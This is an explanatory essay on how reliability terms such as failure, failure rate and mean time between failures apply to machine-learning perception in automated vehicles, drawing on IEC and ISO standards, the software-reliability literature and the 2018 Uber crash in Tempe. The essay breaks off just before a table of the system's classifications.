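# Defining reliability for machine-learning perception when no component has failed

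## What engineers mean by failure and reliability

Perception software in an automated vehicle uses data from cameras, radar and other sensors to describe which objects surround the vehicle, where they are and how they move. Much of it relies on machine learning, so engineers fit it to examples instead of writing out its rules. Suppose a car with this software drives towards a person standing in its lane. The camera is undamaged and the computer carries out every instruction correctly, but the software reports an empty lane and the car keeps its speed. A technician who inspected the car afterwards would find every component in order, and the software would very probably report an empty lane again if given the same image.

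This may not be a failure as reliability engineers define the word, although most people would call it one. The distinction matters because calculating a failure rate requires deciding which events count as failures.

### Fault, error and failure

The usual vocabulary comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes international standards for electrical technology and publishes its terms in an online dictionary, Electropedia. The easiest term is error, which Electropedia's *error* (2024) defines as a discrepancy between a value or condition that a system has computed, observed or measured and the true, specified or theoretically correct one. If a system reports an empty lane when a person is standing in it, the report is an error however the definition is read.

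Failure and fault are harder to define, partly because the standards differ on which comes first. Electropedia treats *failure* as an event, the "loss of ability to perform as required", and *fault* (2015) as a state, the inability to perform as required because of something internal. On this account the failure usually comes first and results in the fault. For example, a bearing seizes, and the motor then has a seized bearing. In IEC 61508, the IEC's general standard on the functional safety of electronic systems, the fault comes first. Its definition, as reprinted by the OPC Foundation, an industrial-automation body, is that a fault is an abnormal condition that may reduce or remove a unit's capability to perform its function.

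For software, the second order is the useful one. The defect (the fault) is in the product from the day it ships. At some point it produces a wrong internal state or value (the error), and the user may then lose the service the product was meant to provide (the failure). An error need not lead to a failure, according to a note in the IEC 61508 definition of error, which the OPC Foundation also reprints. For example, a distance estimate that is four centimetres off is an error, but no car would brake differently because of it.

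The empty-lane report can be a failure under IEC 61508. The definition, as reprinted by the OPC Foundation, includes both the end of a unit's ability to perform its function and its operation "in any way other than as required". The second part covers equipment that keeps running but does the wrong thing. The empty-lane report fits that description, provided that someone had stated what the software was required to do.

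ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary volume of the functional-safety standard ISO 26262, defines failure more narrowly, as the termination of an intended behaviour because a fault has manifested itself. The 2011 edition required only a loss of the ability to perform a function as required, and a note there named incorrect specification as a source of failure. Since 2018 a failure has required a fault, and it is hard to point to one in the undamaged car. One could argue that software which misses a person is in an abnormal condition, but one could also argue that it is in exactly the condition its makers built and released, and the second reading seems closer to how engineers use the word "fault". Electropedia's *failure* (2020), from the lighting part of the dictionary, goes further, with a note that the concept as defined there does not apply to items consisting only of software.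 An entry written for lighting should not carry much weight for cars, but it shows how closely the older idea of failure is tied to things that wear out.

### Random and systematic failures

IEC 61508 also sorts failures by cause. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from degradation, such as a capacitor drying out or a solder joint cracking. A systematic failure has a deterministic link to a certain cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or something similar can remove it, so replacing the part with an identical one does not help. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014) repeats the IEC 61508 wording. The general dictionary entry, Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2015), emphasizes that the failure recurs consistently under particular conditions, so an engineer can reproduce it deliberately by applying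 them again. The cause can lie as far back as the specification.

The distinction between random and systematic failures is not clear-cut. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, Morgan (2018) objected that a few stray photons can flip a bit in memory, which is physically random but hardly degradation. She also asked how documenting a systematic failure could eliminate it.

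The empty-lane report is a systematic failure, if it belongs in either class. Nothing in the car had degraded. The cause of the miss dates from development, and every car with the same software version has it. ISO 21448, a separate road-vehicle standard, calls this sort of weakness a functional insufficiency, a term that applies even when nothing has malfunctioned.

A systematic failure can occur at an unpredictable time. Schäbe (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure*, explains that in hardware the defect is fixed, but the circumstance that activates it arises at random. In one of his examples, a system cannot withstand certain temperatures that its specification includes, so it works until the weather reaches them. In another, a mechanical part that was designed too small fails through fatigue, a random failure mechanism that a sturdier part would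 have prevented.

Schäbe also claims that nobody has ever described systematic failures with probabilistic models, because nobody knows how, but this seems too strong by his own account. If the trigger occurs with a stable frequency, so does the failure, and he grants that a probabilistic model might still be valid in such cases. He argues more convincingly that the model might not be valid. For example, equipment that cannot withstand the high voltage of a railway's traction system fails as soon as it is exposed to that voltage, so a failure rate measured in a laboratory where the voltage never occurred is useless for predicting failures in service.

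### Reliability as a probability

Electropedia's *reliability* (2015) defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given interval and under given conditions. A companion entry, Electropedia's *reliability*, defines it as the probability of performing as required over that interval and under those conditions. Engineers write this probability as R(t) when the interval runs from zero to t. The conditions include the environment and the mode of operation, and a reliability figure has no clear meaning without them. The interval can be measured in units other than time, such as operating cycles or distance travelled.

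To calculate R(t) one needs the failure rate, λ. Take an item that is still working at time t, find the probability that it fails within the next short interval, divide by the length of the interval, and let that length shrink towards zero. This is the construction in Electropedia's *failure rate* (2017). In general the result changes as the item ages. If it stays constant, then of all the items that have survived to time t a fraction λΔt fails during the next short interval Δt, so that R(t + Δt) = R(t)(1 − λΔt). Letting Δt shrink gives dR/dt = −λR, and since every item works at the start, R(0) = 1. The solution is

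R(t) = exp(−λt)

which is also the reliability function in USACE's *ETL 1110-2-560*, a technical letter from the US Army Corps of Engineers. The average lifetime under this formula is 1/λ. For equipment that people repair and put back into service, the corresponding average is the mean time between failures:

MTBF = 1/λ

Electropedia's *mean operating time between failures* (2015) restricts the term to repairable items. For non-repairable items, engineers use mean time to failure. According to Electropedia's *mean operating time to failure* (2015), the reciprocal relation between mean time to failure and a constant failure rate also holds for repairable items if a repair leaves the item as good as new.

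A hypothetical but plausible voltage regulator in a camera might have a failure rate of 100 FIT, where one FIT is one failure in a billion operating hours. Its failure rate λ is then 0.0000001 per hour, and its mean time between failures is 10 million hours, or about 1,140 years. Over 8,000 hours of driving, roughly the life of a car, R = exp(−0.0008) = 0.9992, so about eight regulators in ten thousand will fail, or some 800 in a fleet of a million cars. The mean describes how often failures occur in a large population before wear sets in, not how long one regulator is expected to last.

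The formula applies to those good years. The failure rate of hardware typically follows a "bathtub" curve, high at first as weak parts fail, then flat, then rising with wear. The exponential distribution models the flat stretch and, according to the US standards institute NIST, is the only distribution with a constant failure rate. Schäbe says analysts use it so widely because they lack the data for anything better or did not think of the alternatives. Manufacturers can keep the assumption roughly true by running parts in before delivery and replacing them before they age. Perception software has no running-in period and does not wear out, and there is serious doubt about whether its failure rate is constant for other reasons.

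Even for hardware, a failure rate is "not an intrinsic and immutable property" of equipment, according to IEC's *Electric components* (2025), a collection of generic failure rates for parts such as capacitors and relays. The rate varies with the conditions of use, maintenance, how people measure it, and how they define failure. ISO defines the term "failure rate" for hardware elements only, so a road-vehicle engineer who wants a failure rate for perception software has to supply the definition as well as the data.

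### How a learned detector works

The piece of perception software that finds objects in an image is the detector. Designs differ, but a common one works like this:

1. The camera delivers the image as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel, for red, green and blue.
2. A neural network passes these numbers through a long series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones to larger shapes.
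3. For each of many positions in the image, the last layers produce the coordinates of a rectangular box and a confidence score for each type of object, such as pedestrian, cyclist or car.
4. Ordinary code throws away the boxes whose scores fall below a threshold. Where several boxes cover the same object, it keeps the one with the highest score.

The output is a short list of labelled boxes, for instance a pedestrian with a score of 0.87 at certain coordinates. The score is not necessarily a probability, because the share of boxes scoring 0.87 that are correct could be well above or below 87 per cent. A person missing from the list may have had a box that the code discarded because its score, for example 0.38, was below the threshold of 0.5.

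A network of this kind can have millions of weights, and no engineer chooses them one by one. People draw the correct boxes on a large set of images. A training program runs the network on those images, measures how far its boxes differ from the drawn ones, changes every weight slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this many times. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, cites the official textbook case of machine learning, the line y = θ₀ + θ₁x, where the program finds the two parameters from data. Training a detector works the same way, but with far more parameters and a more complicated curve.

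Engineers work this way because nobody can specify, in terms of pixels, what a person looks like from behind, under an umbrella, or half hidden by a van. Ladkin calls a subject matter "vague" to the extent that questions about it lack determinate answers, and he holds that networks of this kind are tools for building models of vague domains. A reviewer can compare a line of conventional code with the requirement it implements, but no requirement corresponds to a single weight in a network. Ladkin adds that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle software whose internal workings are hard to analyze, and he cites research on networks whose decisions depended on the order in which they had received their training data. The IEC's draft of a new definitions volume for IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds terms for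 classes of software technology that include artificial intelligence. The draft was still open to change when the IEC circulated it.

Developers normally freeze the weights before release. After that, the network is a fixed calculation that gives the same boxes for the same image, with some exceptions. Some processors add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding and can occasionally move a score across the threshold. Some systems also carry information over from earlier images. But the main source of variation is changes in the scene. Small differences between two successive images of one person can produce very different outputs. In March 2018, an experimental Uber vehicle killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Ladkin recounts that the sensors had detected her, but the software's classification of her kept changing and resetting during the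 last five seconds before the crash.

### Misses, false alarms and overlap

Testers score a detector by comparing its boxes with the ground truth, a reference description of the scene that usually consists of boxes drawn by people. Failing to report an object that is present is a miss, or false negative, and reporting one that is not there is a false alarm, or false positive.

The true box and the reported box for one person almost never coincide exactly, so testers need a rule for when they match. The usual measure is intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical ones. If the true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the reported box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, they share 3,000 square pixels and together cover 5,000, which gives 0.6. If the reported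 box is 20 pixels off, they share 2,000 and cover 6,000, which gives 0.33. With the common threshold of 0.5, the first reported box counts as a correct detection. The second counts as a false alarm and, unless another box matches the person, also as a miss, even though the detector plainly responded to someone being there.

Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. If a set of images contains 200 pedestrians and the detector reports 190 boxes, 180 of them correct, precision is 180/190, or 0.95, and recall is 180/200, or 0.90, with ten false alarms and twenty misses. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, so developers can trade one kind of error for the other without retraining the detector.

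Those twenty misses could be twenty different people, each missed in a single image and detected again in the next, or one person missed in twenty images in a row. At ten images a second, twenty images last two seconds, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel 28 metres. Recall is 0.90 in both cases, and the number of misses per hour of driving is also the same. Neither figure depends on whether the missed person stood in the lane or behind a fence, or whether the car's radar had detected them, so misses per hour cannot simply be called a failure rate. Hardly anyone disputes that a burnt-out regulator counts as a failure, but it is less clear what event should count as one when every part of the car has worked as its makers built it.

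## What mean time between failures assumes, and where perception software departs from it

Once the engineers testing a detector agree which of its misses and false alarms count as failures, they can calculate a mean time between failures by dividing the hours driven by the number of failures. This figure predicts future failures only under several conditions, which voltage regulators roughly meet but detectors often do not.

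### A failed state that someone can repair

When a voltage regulator burns out, it stays broken until someone replaces it, so the time between failures has a clear start and end. But a detector that misses a pedestrian may detect her a second later without any repair, after she has turned or the car has left the glare.

Testers can still count failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a rate of occurrence of failures appropriate for a system that actively controls a dangerous process, and such a rate requires countable events but no repairs. However, it is difficult to tell one event from the next. If each miss lasts for twenty successive images, testers can count it as one failure or as twenty, and the mean time between failures is twenty times longer if they count it as one.

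The mean may also not exist. Littlewood (1979), in *How to Measure Software Reliability and How Not To*, advised engineers not to use mean time to failure or mean time between failures for software unless they were certain that these means existed. In the simplest problem case, a program has some probability of containing no fault that its users will ever trigger, which makes its mean time to failure infinite.

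Uncertainty about the failure rate can have the same effect. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If an observer knows very little about a program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that it will run another 1,000 hours without one, and a 1 in 11 chance that it will run another 10,000. The median time to the first failure is therefore another 1,000 hours. The mean is infinite, because it equals the area under the curve of survival probability against time, which grows without limit as the time increases. The average failure rate, taken over the same uncertainty, is finite, at one failure per 1,000 hours. It is therefore safer to quote failures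 per hour than hours per failure, especially when testers have seen few failures or none.

### Units that fail independently

The regulators in a fleet of cars fail at scattered times because each one ages separately. The detectors, however, are copies of one program and have the same weaknesses. If the detector tends to overlook cyclists who ride out of the shadow of a certain bridge into the evening sun, every car that meets a cyclist there at that time of day may make the same mistake. Some cars will get it right, since no two receive exactly the same image, but the errors will cluster.

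Clustering does not change the average failure rate. If 100,000 cars each drive for an hour a day, and failures occur once per 10,000 hours on average, the fleet will average ten failures a day whether or not the failures are linked. If they are independent, the daily count will lie between 3 and 18 on about 99 days in 100. If they are linked, the fleet could go a month without any and then have 300 on one clear evening. The mean time between failures is the same in both cases, so a manufacturer could not tell from it alone whether its fleet's failures were linked.

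Dependence also weakens the evidence from a large fleet. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object that running a million copies of a program for an hour each is not the same as running one copy for a million hours, because some faults may appear only after a long run. Car fleets have a further problem, since a million cars driving during the same hour around noon would collect a million hours of experience without encountering low sun.

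Engineers often rely on independence when they install two components to do the same job. If each fails on one occasion in a thousand, independently of the other, both fail together only once in a million. Littlewood and Strigini explain why this calculation does not work for software, even if separate teams write the two programs. Some inputs are harder than others, and an input on which one program fails is probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too. Suppose that 1% of scenes are hard, and that each of two detectors misses the pedestrian in half of the hard scenes and in none of the others. Each detector then misses 0.5% of pedestrians. If the misses were independent, both detectors would miss the same pedestrian once in 40,000 scenes. They actually do so once in 400, even if the difficulty of the scene is the only thing that links their misses.

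Daniels and Tudor recount an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs were extremely reliable individually, but more than one program failed on the same test substantially more often than expected. Separate development can still help. In the example, a second detector halves the number of misses, though this is a much smaller improvement than multiplying the two failure probabilities suggests.

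### A constant rate

The exponential formula requires a constant failure rate. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) write in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* that the failure rate of car sensors is not constant, because their performance depends on weather, dirt and the properties of the objects around them.

Consider a detector that fails once per 10,000 hours in ordinary light and once per 100 hours in low sun. To find its overall failure rate, multiply the rate in each condition by the share of driving hours spent in it, and add the results:

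λ = (share in ordinary light × 1/10,000) + (share in low sun × 1/100)

| Share of hours in low sun | Failures in ordinary light per 10,000 hours driven | Failures in low sun per 10,000 hours driven | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 1 | about 5,000 hours |
| 10% | 0.90 | 10 | about 920 hours |

The software is identical in both rows. The only difference is how often its users drive into low sun, which is part of the operational profile, the record of how often each kind of condition or input occurs in real use. A manufacturer could move the cars to a place with more low sun and cut the mean time between failures by more than 80% without changing a line of code. (It is tempting to average the two times, 10,000 and 100 hours, instead of the two rates. With 10% low sun that gives about 9,000 hours, almost ten times too long.)

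An average over conditions can still be accurate in the long run. Over 8,000 hours of driving with 80 hours in low sun, the expected number of failures is 0.79 in ordinary light and 0.80 in low sun, so the probability of no failures is exp(−1.59), or about 20%. The exponential formula with the mean of 5,000 hours gives the same answer. But the formula is very inaccurate for a single trip. A commuter who drives for an hour into the setting sun has a 1% chance of a failure, while the formula gives 0.02%.

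A mean can still be meaningful when the failure rate varies, but it describes the detector only under a particular operational profile. Publishing the rate for each condition also helps, because users with different driving habits can then recalculate the mean. The recalculation is less accurate when the categories are broad. "Low sun" covers dry and wet roads, clean and dirty windscreens, and pedestrians in dark and light coats, so its rate of one failure per 100 hours is itself an average.

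### Operating hours as the measure of exposure

A regulator ages while it has power, so hours of operation are a sensible measure of its opportunity to fail. A detector, however, can miss a pedestrian only when one is present. Suppose it misses one in every 100,000 pedestrians it encounters. In a city centre, where it might encounter 200 an hour, it will miss one every 500 hours on average. On a motorway, with one pedestrian every ten hours, it will miss one every million hours on average. Someone comparing two detectors by hours between misses could easily choose the worse one because its maker had tested it on motorways.

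Other industries choose a reliability measure to fit the hazard. Engineers use the probability of failure on demand for a reactor protection system, which acts only when something else has gone wrong. Littlewood and Strigini suggest counting failures of flight-control electronics per flight instead of per hour, because a safety-related failure is most likely at take-off and landing, and even a long flight has only one of each.

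A detector's failure rates need more than one unit. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, discusses a simplified device that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The device can fail to respond to a trigger signal, and those failures can be counted per trigger. It could also order a shutdown when no trigger has arrived, and Ladkin treats those failures as events in continuous time because there is no trigger to count them against. A pedestrian detector's misses and false alarms differ in the same way. Misses are naturally counted per pedestrian encountered, but false alarms can occur on an empty road, so they are naturally counted per hour or per kilometre.

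Engineers can still calculate a mean time between failures if they know how many pedestrians a car encounters per hour, because they can then convert misses per encounter into misses per hour. The encounter rate is again part of the operational profile. The conversion also requires encounters to be reasonably alike, but a child stepping out from behind a parked van differs considerably from an adult waiting at a crossing.

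### A product that stays the same

Old failure statistics still apply after a mechanic replaces a burnt-out regulator with another of the same type, but when developers correct a weakness in a detector, they change the product that the statistics described. Daniels and Tudor hold that a reliability claim is valid only for the version tested, on the same hardware and with an identical operational profile, and that testing must restart after any change unless someone can justify keeping the earlier data.

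In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) point out that if a company saw a fatal failure while testing an automated car, it would have to redesign the car, which could make its data on fatalities obsolete. They accept a constant failure rate for an unchanging vehicle in statistically unchanging conditions, but developers expect their learned components to improve as testing proceeds.

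Software engineers use reliability growth models for products that change in this way. These models extrapolate the trend in the lengths of the failure-free periods between successive corrections. Littlewood and Strigini applied one to test data from a command and control system. After the 40th failure, when the system had run for a total of 6,380 units of time, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. After the 130th, the total was 74,364 and the mean was 1,054. The system had run for nearly twelve times as long, but the estimated mean was less than four times as long. This is probably because the faults that cause frequent failures are found first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

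Most reliability growth models assume that each correction works, or that occasional setbacks average out. Littlewood and Strigini consider this unacceptable for safety-critical software, because a bad correction can make a program worse by any amount. The assumption is even more doubtful for a detector. A programmer correcting conventional code may change a few lines and can often work out which functions they affect. Retraining can change every weight in the network, so a detector that has learned to find people in low sun could start to miss some that it used to find in rain.

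Zhao and colleagues nevertheless tried growth models on 51 months of road-test data from Waymo, which develops automated taxis. They counted disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the software. They checked each model's past forecasts against what happened next, corrected for its typical errors, and concluded that such forecasts could help plan tests. They warn against using disengagements per mile as an indicator of safety, partly because better software may make the human driver less ready to take over when it matters.

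Zhao and colleagues also give a reason why a car's failure rate might stay roughly constant while its learned software changes. A simpler safety system without machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, might prevent most accidents whichever version of the detector is running. But they call this only a first approximation, because a new detector makes different errors and the safety system may handle them less well.

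How much an update interferes with estimating reliability depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose a developer releases a new version every month, and the true mean time between failures is 5,000 hours. Fifty test cars that each drive eight hours a day would accumulate 12,000 hours per version and have two or three failures, far too few to tell whether the update helped. A fleet of 100,000 customer cars that each drive an hour a day would accumulate 3 million hours and have about 600 failures. The developer could then make a new estimate for every version, although customers would be exposed to the failures.

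### The dispute over whether software has a failure rate

Some engineers reject the idea of a failure rate for software. They usually argue that a program is deterministic, meaning that the same input and internal state always produce the same behavior, so there is nothing random for a probability to describe.

Littlewood was an early critic of careless borrowing from hardware, as the title of *MTBF is meaningless in software reliability* (1975) suggests, but he objected to the mean, not to probability. Singpurwalla (1995) went further in *The failure rate of software*, arguing that it generally makes no mathematical sense to speak of a program's failure rate, and that where it does, the rate is "personal" and exists only in the engineer's mind. On this view, two engineers who know different things about a program can give it different failure rates without either being wrong.

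Littlewood and Strigini (2000) argue in *Software Reliability and Dependability* that software failures should be described with probabilities even though they are systematic. The word "systematic" describes only how a fault produces a failure. Users are interested in when failures occur, which depends on which inputs arrive. Nobody can predict all future inputs, and nobody knows which untried ones will cause a failure, so the sequence of failures is uncertain. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024) make a related distinction between deterministic and predictable behaviour in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*.

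The argument can be written as a formula. Let F be the set of scenes in which the detector fails, and let P(x) be the probability that the next scene is x. The probability of failure in the next scene is

p = sum of P(x) over all scenes x in F

The software determines F and its surroundings determine P(x), so p depends on both. In 2015, Nick Tudor argued on an engineers' mailing list that the environment may be random but the software is not, so software has no "reliability". Littlewood (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, proposed referring instead to the reliability of a "(software, environment) pair". This seems to settle most of the disagreement about determinism.

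Singpurwalla's point still partly holds. An engineer's estimate of p is personal in the sense that it depends on what the engineer knows and assumes, and Littlewood and Strigini themselves use probability to express confidence. But how often low sun occurs on a road and how the detector responds to it don't depend on anyone's opinion, so if conditions are stable, p has a value that an engineer can get wrong.

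Standards also disagree about whether to assess software probabilistically. According to Daniels and Tudor, IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing of software, while the aviation software standard DO-178C warns that developing software to a given level does not give it a failure rate. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) quotes the US military standard MIL-STD-882E, which says the failure probability of a single software function "cannot be based on historical data". According to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), the established approach for critical software is to apply increasingly rigorous techniques instead of measuring random failures.

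Careful specification and code review can greatly reduce the faults in a braking controller, but they are less useful for a detector, whose main weaknesses are in weights that no reviewer can compare with a requirement. Developers of perception software therefore need statistical evidence more than developers of conventional software do, even though such evidence is harder to interpret for perception software.

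### What a valid failure rate requires

Daniels and Tudor revived the dispute with counterexamples. In one, a program adds one to a counter each time it runs. The counter cannot go above 65,535, so the program works 65,535 times and fails on the next run. In another, a program that mishandles 29 February starts running on 1 March 2016, completes 35,040 hours without failure, and fails the next day, just when an observer who trusted its record would have been most confident.

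Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, reply that testing a date-dependent program without a proper sample of dates is a textbook mistake and no reason to give up statistics. Ladkin answers the example of a program with a counter by defining the conditions for a Bernoulli process, the simplest model of repeated success or failure. The engineer must define what counts as a trial, and each trial must have the same probability of success, regardless of earlier results. A program that keeps a counter between runs does not meet these conditions, but it would if someone reset its memory before each trial.

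Successive images of one person are too similar to be independent trials of a detector, and some systems also carry information from one image to the next. A complete encounter with a pedestrian is a better candidate for a trial, if the system starts each encounter in much the same state.

Some safety systems can meet these conditions. Littlewood and Strigini consider the Bernoulli model reasonable for reactor protection systems, where demands may come a year apart and so are unlikely to influence one another. The software-based primary protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England was allowed to fail on at most one demand in a thousand, and statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that it met this requirement.

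These replies show that the counterexamples do not defeat statistical testing in general. But Daniels and Tudor make a stronger point: it is very difficult to identify everything in the environment that a program depends on. Ladkin illustrates this with a company that sells fair coins. It has tested them indoors in summer, and a customer wants to toss them in a windy beer garden in winter. The time of day will not matter, but the wind may, and temperature or humidity could have some effect. The company can promise its results only for the circumstances that it believes make a difference.

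Ladkin's shutdown device has a single input line, but an image can contain millions of numbers, and nobody has a full list of the features that affect a detector's output. Engineers can do without a list by testing on a random sample of the trips that customers will make, which will include unlisted conditions in roughly the right proportions, apart from very rare ones. They still have to assume that future trips will resemble the sample. Thomas (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, says this assumption is usually hidden and doubts that high confidence in it is easy to justify.

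A safety standard allows a system a certain rate of dangerous random failures. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) propose assigning part of this allowed rate to the errors of the learned component. They argue that machine learning amounts to fitting a statistical model, so some errors are unavoidable and an assessor should try to calculate their probability.

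One example is a program that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement that is normally distributed within each group. Suppose the left group has a mean of 0, the right group has a mean of 6, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the program sets the boundary at 3. It will then misclassify a left object with probability 1 − Φ(3), or about 1 in 740, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. In practice, the program has to estimate the means and standard deviations from samples, which adds uncertainty.

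The proposal is useful, but the budget depends on conditions outside the software. If something like glare moved the mean of the left group from 0 to 1, the error probability would rise to about 1 in 44, although the program had not changed. Braband and Schäbe recognize this danger and require representative training data and similar environments for all copies of the system. They also describe the software's behaviour as random, which is misleading for a network with frozen weights, because the randomness is in the inputs. In the low-sun example, a detector that used a quarter of the budget in a place with 1% low sun would exceed the whole budget in a place with 10%, because its failure rate would be about five and a half times as high.

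Stating the operational profile therefore answers the objections that the failure rate varies and that hours are a poor measure of exposure, since both concern how often something happens. It does not make failures independent, so it is still invalid to apply the exponential formula to a whole fleet or to multiply the failure probabilities of two detectors. After an update, the old figure does not describe the new version unless there is evidence that the two behave alike. Mean time between failures, in its strict sense, also assumes a repair that restores the product to its earlier condition, which does not fit a detector. This leaves an average number of failures per hour or per encounter, for one version of the software and one profile.

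### Inputs that an attacker chooses

Even that average depends on inputs occurring independently of the detector's weaknesses. Sunsets happen regardless of how well a detector handles them, but an attacker who has found a scene in which the detector fails can produce that scene deliberately. This leaves the set F unchanged but lets the attacker decide how often the car encounters inputs from it. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 100,000 in ordinary traffic might miss every person who wears a pattern designed to fool it.

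Daniels and Tudor describe a similar problem with functions that an attacker has hidden in a program. The program may work normally for many years until the attacker's chosen conditions occur, and no amount of ordinary operation before then will reveal the danger.

Stating the operational profile does not help with deliberate attacks, because the attacker can change it after the test. Treating attacks as one more condition with its own yearly frequency is also unreliable, because attackers learn from one another and a trick that works on one car will probably work on others with the same software. The number of attacks could be zero for years and then rise sharply once someone publishes a method.

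## Functional insufficiency as a cause of hazards without a broken part

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with cars that behave dangerously although nothing in them has broken. It defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazardous behaviour related to functional insufficiencies. The standard applies to functions that rely on complex sensors and algorithms to understand their surroundings, from driver assistance to driverless cars. Its 2019 forerunner considered machine learning only in cars with a supervising driver, according to *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020).

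### From insufficiency to harm

The standard treats harm as the end of a chain of causes, which Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, describe in detail. For a missed pedestrian, it could run like this:

1. The car has a functional insufficiency. Its detector finds too few pedestrians against bright backgrounds.
2. A triggering condition activates the insufficiency. The car approaches a pedestrian with the low sun behind her.
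3. A component produces a wrong output. The detector reports an empty lane.
4. The vehicle as a whole behaves hazardously. It does not brake.
5. The behaviour occurs in conditions where it can cause harm, which makes it a hazardous event. The pedestrian is in the lane, and the car is getting close.
6. The car injures her, unless someone prevents it. The driver might brake, or she might jump clear.

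The chain can stop at any step. If the radar detects the pedestrian, the car may brake despite the detector's mistake. If the detector misses her in only one image, the car can make up for the delay by braking slightly harder. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore add the hazardous error pattern, which specifies how large or long-lasting errors must be to cause hazardous behaviour.

Conditions in the scene can affect what the car's sensors record, whether its behaviour leads to harm, or both. Road friction affects whether the car can stop in time but not the camera image, an obstacle's colour affects only the image, and the obstacle's presence affects both. Triggering conditions act through the car's inputs, so an engineer looking for them can ignore anything that does not affect sensor data, maps or other inputs.

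A weakness counts as a functional insufficiency only if it can lead to hazardous behaviour, so testers cannot identify insufficiencies by examining a detector alone. One that misses people beyond 60 metres may be adequate in a delivery robot that moves at walking pace but dangerous in a car on a country road. A 2021 draft of ISO's standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* suggests the term "potential functional insufficiency" for a weakness whose effects nobody has yet established.

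### Specification and performance

An insufficiency of specification is a requirement that is wrong, incomplete or missing. Czarnecki and Kuwajima give the example of a detection range too short for the conditions the car operates in. A car that travels at 100 km/h, takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 105 metres to stop. If its makers required the detector to find pedestrians at 80 metres, a detector that met this requirement every time would still let the car hit a stationary pedestrian at about 57 km/h.

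A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do. If the makers of the same car had required a range of 120 metres, which is enough, but their detector found only nine in ten pedestrians at that distance, they could retrain it or add another sensor. In the 80-metre case, the detector already meets the requirement, so the makers would have to change the requirement or restrict the car's use, for example by limiting its speed to 80 km/h, from which it could stop in about 72 metres.

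The two are often difficult to separate in a learned detector. A detector that tends to miss people in wheelchairs may have been trained on too few images of them, perhaps because nobody had written down that the images should include wheelchairs.

### How malfunctions differ

ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO explains that this older standard assumes that the intended functionality is safe and deals with faults that make the car depart from it. All the causes in this table could lead to the same missed pedestrian:

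| Cause | Type | Standard | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cracked solder joint cuts off the camera | Random hardware failure | ISO 26262 | Replace the part |
| A programming mistake shifts every box to the left | Systematic fault | ISO 26262 | Correct the code |
| The required detection range is too short | Insufficiency of specification | ISO 21448 | Change the requirement or limit the speed |
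| The detector finds too few people in low sun | Performance insufficiency | ISO 21448 | Retrain it, add a sensor or restrict its use |

A car can also detect malfunctions more easily than functional insufficiencies while it is driving. Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, mention error-correcting codes, which repair corrupted data, and watchdog monitors, which can detect that a program has stopped responding. If a detector responds on time but wrongly reports an empty lane, neither of these checks would catch the error, and neither would a second copy of the detector.

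In *The Safety Shell*, Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023) point out that detecting a functional insufficiency requires knowing the ground truth. A test driver watching the road can approximate it. A car without a driver needs at least two different systems to compare, and when they disagree, it may not be clear which is wrong. The comparison can still be useful. In simulations by Fu and colleagues, the driving software Apollo detected a cyclist only after the cyclist had crossed the car's path, while Autoware.Auto, a less capable system overall, had tracked the cyclist earlier.

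ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention while an assistance system is running. It leaves deliberate attacks to a cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

### The crash in Tempe

Inattention of this kind contributed to the nighttime Uber crash in Tempe that killed Elaine Herzberg. The most detailed account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The automated driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and the investigators ruled out the car's mechanical condition as a factor.

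The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The table lists its changing classifications and the path it predicted for her each time:

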